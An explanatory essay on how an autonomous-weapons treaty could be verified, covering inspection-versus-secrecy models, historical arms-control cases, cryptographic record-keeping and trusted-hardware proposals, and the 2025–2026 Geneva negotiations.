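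The following figures are invented. Let $\delta = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $k = 0.1$ and $W_n = 8$. This value of $\delta$ means there is 10 to divide. Without a deal the two states would fight, which would give A 6 and B 2 and destroy the other 2. Inspections shift that outcome in A's favour.

| Monitoring | Chance of detection | Conflict value for A and B | Transparency condition | Security condition |
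|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own intelligence | 20% | 6 and 2 | Fails: 0.65 is less than 0.98 | Not needed |
| Limited inspections | 60% | 6.5 and 1.5 | Met: 1.22 exceeds 1.07 | Met: 9.63 is less than 10 |
| Unlimited inspections | 90% | 7.5 and 0.5 | Met: 1.66 exceeds 1.25 | Fails: 10.53 exceeds 10 |

Only limited inspections work here. If they detected cheating just 40 percent of the time, they would also fail the transparency condition (0.94 against 1.07), and none of the three arrangements would support a deal. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Designers of inspections should therefore try to reduce what inspectors learn by accident.

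### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq had to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended them by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, link the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme but were also where he lived. The office that concealed the programmes also handled his security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

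Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track it without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. It had promised to protect France against a German attack, and ministers feared France would stop believing the promise if it saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

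The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in their 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later proposed access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

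These cases fit the theory, but there are competing explanations. Some scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control, and others argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that American investigators proved this after the invasion, at modest cost, though they were working in an occupied country. The Iraqi case also differs from the model, in which both states know how dangerous inspections are for B. The United States was largely unaware of how much they threatened Saddam.

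The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspections.

Political scientists have since compared 24 weapon technologies to find out where the problem is worst, looking at how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Nuclear plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they are isolated from most other military activity, so many states accept inspectors there.

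Drones have had both problems since about 2006, and cyber weapons and biotechnology have had them for longer. The researchers found only one arms control agreement covering a technology with both problems, the Biological Weapons Convention, which is very hard to verify. They did not rate autonomy software separately because they excluded components, but it would probably rate worse than the drones that carry it.

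### One drone, two kinds of software

A ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew and somewhere to attach weapons. However, around 40 countries already have armed drones, according to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), and they are unlikely to give them up soon. Altmann wants states to ban autonomous attacks instead and keep remotely controlled weapons legal.

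That distinction may depend entirely on software. Some drones could find, track and rank targets on their own, needing a person only to approve the attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warn that making such a drone fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. Armed forces are unlikely to let a rival read the software, and even if they did, they could load another version after the inspectors left. A signed statement of the software version would show which version was running that day, but the inspectors would still need to know what it could do.

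In Coe and Vaynman's model, the software in autonomous weapons makes a deal harder. A force can change software quickly, so $\lambda$ is high. Satellites can't photograph the change, so $\tau$ is low without inspectors. The code that requires a person's approval may be on the same computer as the recognition model and radio settings, so inspecting it could greatly increase $W_A$.

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a force would have to test powerful autonomous weapons extensively and could not easily hide tests on that scale. The argument was more convincing in 2013. Drones in Ukraine can now finish an attack after losing their video link, so test flights of a permitted drone may look much like those of a prohibited one.

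### Checking an attack afterwards

Gubrud and Altmann's solution is to stop trying to prove what a drone could do and check how each attack happened. Their scheme uses the same kind of hash that protects a tamper-evident log:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
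2. A "glass box" at the station calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time. The name refers to the box's published design, which anyone can examine.
3. The station sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon. That box also stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly copy the contents of both boxes.
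5. Months later, the organisation requests the full records of certain attacks and checks them against the hashes. It can choose attacks at random or pick suspicious ones, such as an attack by more separate groups of drones than the state could have had operators for.

If the records match, the organisation knows that nobody has altered them since the boxes stored the hashes, that a command came before the shot, and that the station and weapon were in contact. It does not know whether the operator exercised any judgement, because someone who approved every target the software suggested would also produce matching records. Reviewers could, however, see how long each approval took.

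Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only gibberish. This is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them could show how often a state attacks and when. The organisation would need to protect the times or delay collecting them.

Drones that destroy themselves are a bigger problem, because they also destroy the glass box. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it strikes. But jamming often cuts the link at that point, and self-destroying drones are among the most common weapons in Ukraine. He expects the extra equipment to cost little compared with developing and maintaining the weapons, which is plausible for a Reaper but less so for a $350 FPV drone.

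A state could also keep a second fleet without glass boxes. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections and national intelligence, which should reveal any violation large enough to threaten another state's security. A small secret fleet might escape notice. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating and that engineers need to develop and test the boxes.

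### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Sealed records protect secrets only until the organisation asks to see them. Cryptography offers ways to reveal less.

**Commitments.** A state commits to a record by handing over a number calculated from it, and opens the commitment later by showing the record. A plain hash is unsafe if the record is easy to guess. If the record only named one of 200 air bases, an inspector could hash all 200 names and look for a match. To prevent this, the state adds a long random number $r$ to the record $m$ before hashing:

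$$C = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

The inspector receives $C$ but cannot work out the record without $r$. The state cannot practically find another record that fits $C$. It could commit this way to every line in a list of its armed drones, then open only the lines for the base inspectors are visiting.

Opening a sample can be quite effective. If 5 percent of a long list of attack records break the rules and inspectors open 50 at random, they have a chance of

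$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

of finding at least one. If only 1 percent break the rules, the chance is about 39 percent. Sampling can't find an attack that the state left off the list, so inspectors also need to compare the list with evidence from the battlefield.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. These proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A state might prove that in each of 400 sealed records, a signed human command came no more than 30 seconds before the shot. Its computer would express this rule as a long series of simple calculations on the hidden records. In many systems, the inspector's computer then checks randomly chosen parts of a scrambled version of those calculations. A false claim would almost certainly fail, but the parts it checks reveal no times, places or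 targets.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a related way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Neutrons passing through a warhead leave a pattern on a set of detectors. Beforehand, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would make. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to the same total, while a fake leaves a visible difference. The inspector chooses which set of loaded detectors to use with each warhead, so the owner cannot prepare a special set for a fake. Glaser, Goldston and others demonstrated the method in 2016 with small metal cubes.

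Inspectors can't check a drone's software by shining neutrons through it, so the proof has to start from data that the state supplies, such as the drone's log. If the state faked the log, it can still produce a valid proof about what the log contains, even though the log doesn't show what the drone did. Engineers can also prove that a particular neural network gave a particular answer, but producing the proof takes much longer than running the network, so a force would probably have to do it after the flight.

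**Trusted hardware.** A secure chip could sit between the drone's computer and its weapon, and release the weapon only after receiving a fresh command signed with an operator's key. This could prevent a prohibited attack, whereas the other methods only help to expose one later. Phones and computers already contain chips that protect keys and check software. Researchers have broken some of these protections, and in 2018 they extracted keys that certain Intel processors used to prove which software they were running. A state that owns the drone would have months to attack the chip, or could bypass it by wiring the computer directly to the weapon.

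Each side would also distrust the other's chip. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on a similar problem in nuclear disarmament and jointly built a detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer. For drones, the two sides could make a batch of chips to a shared design, and inspectors could choose some at random to take apart before the rest went into weapons.

| Method | What it proves | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust | Status |
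|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed attack records | The record is unchanged, and a command came before the shot | Full records of attacks that nobody reviews | Glass boxes, cameras and the organisation; every weapon has a box | Concept; hashing is in wide use |
| Commitments | The state has not changed its declaration | Every entry that the state has not opened | The hash function; the declaration was complete | Common in software |
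| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hidden data satisfy a stated rule | The data themselves | The mathematics and software; the data were genuine | In use in software; tested on metal objects for warhead checks |
| Trusted hardware | Approved code was running, or the weapon required a signed command | The rest of the drone's software | The chip, its maker and the wiring | Commercial chips exist; a treaty version would need new tests |

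### Lighter measures

States could exchange testing practices without letting anyone inspect a drone. They could say, for example, whether they test in snow or under jamming and who can halt a weapon that fails. This would help a neighbour whose test programme is poor, and fewer accidents would make both states safer. They could keep the results secret, though neither could then be sure that the other followed the practices it described. Altmann also suggests exchanging photographs and dimensions of remotely controlled weapons, as European states have done for tanks and other heavy equipment.

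An incident hotline lets a state explain quickly that a drone crossed a border by accident. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But a state that sent the drone deliberately would offer the same explanation. To make its explanation more believable, the drone's owner could immediately send a hash of the drone's records to an intermediary that both sides trust, and release the records later. Altmann proposes such an intermediary as a measure states could adopt before they have a treaty.

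Agreed markings would help states identify unfamiliar drones. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it five days later. China said it had picked up an unidentified device that might endanger shipping. Marking a drone with its owner's name and a contact number would give an enemy almost no useful information. A light that showed when a drone was operating autonomously would reveal more, because an enemy would learn that jamming the control link might not stop the drone. States could also use false markings.

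States can check rules of behaviour without inspecting software, because outsiders can see whether a vehicle follows them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their ships clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. A rule that drone boats must stay 500 metres from crewed ships would apply whether a person or software was steering. An opponent could exploit it by using crewed ships to herd the boats, so the rule would need an exception for boats being deliberately blocked.

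### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. In 2019 its members adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider protection against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists might obtain the weapons. The principle does not require states to show anyone what protection they have chosen.

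A group of government experts then spent three years on a more detailed text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 18, 2025, provides mainly for internal transparency. States should test the weapons realistically and make sure operators and commanders understand what the weapons can and cannot do. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations of the laws of war. The draft encourages states to share their practices for legal reviews, but sharing is voluntary and allows for national security and commercial secrets.

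The draft does not provide for inspection or verification, and it has no equivalent of the 2019 principle on hacking. Some of its requirements would be hard to check from outside. For example, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, but a rival could hardly confirm this without seeing the software or records of its use. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants also complained that the text lacked wording on predictability, traceability and reliability the group had agreed on earlier.

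The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The final text may differ considerably from the December draft. At a meeting later that month, Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The group's chair did not mention verification when he summarised the agreed elements at the same meeting. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's view that the wording on human control creates no new legal standards.

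The treaty's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russian objections over procedure also forced several meetings to be cancelled.

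The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding agreement. It urged states to act on a UN committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

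The experts could use those two years to arrange a trial of sealed attack records, perhaps with unarmed drones. Inspections would be harder to agree on. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members could block them if it feared what inspectors might learn about its drones.
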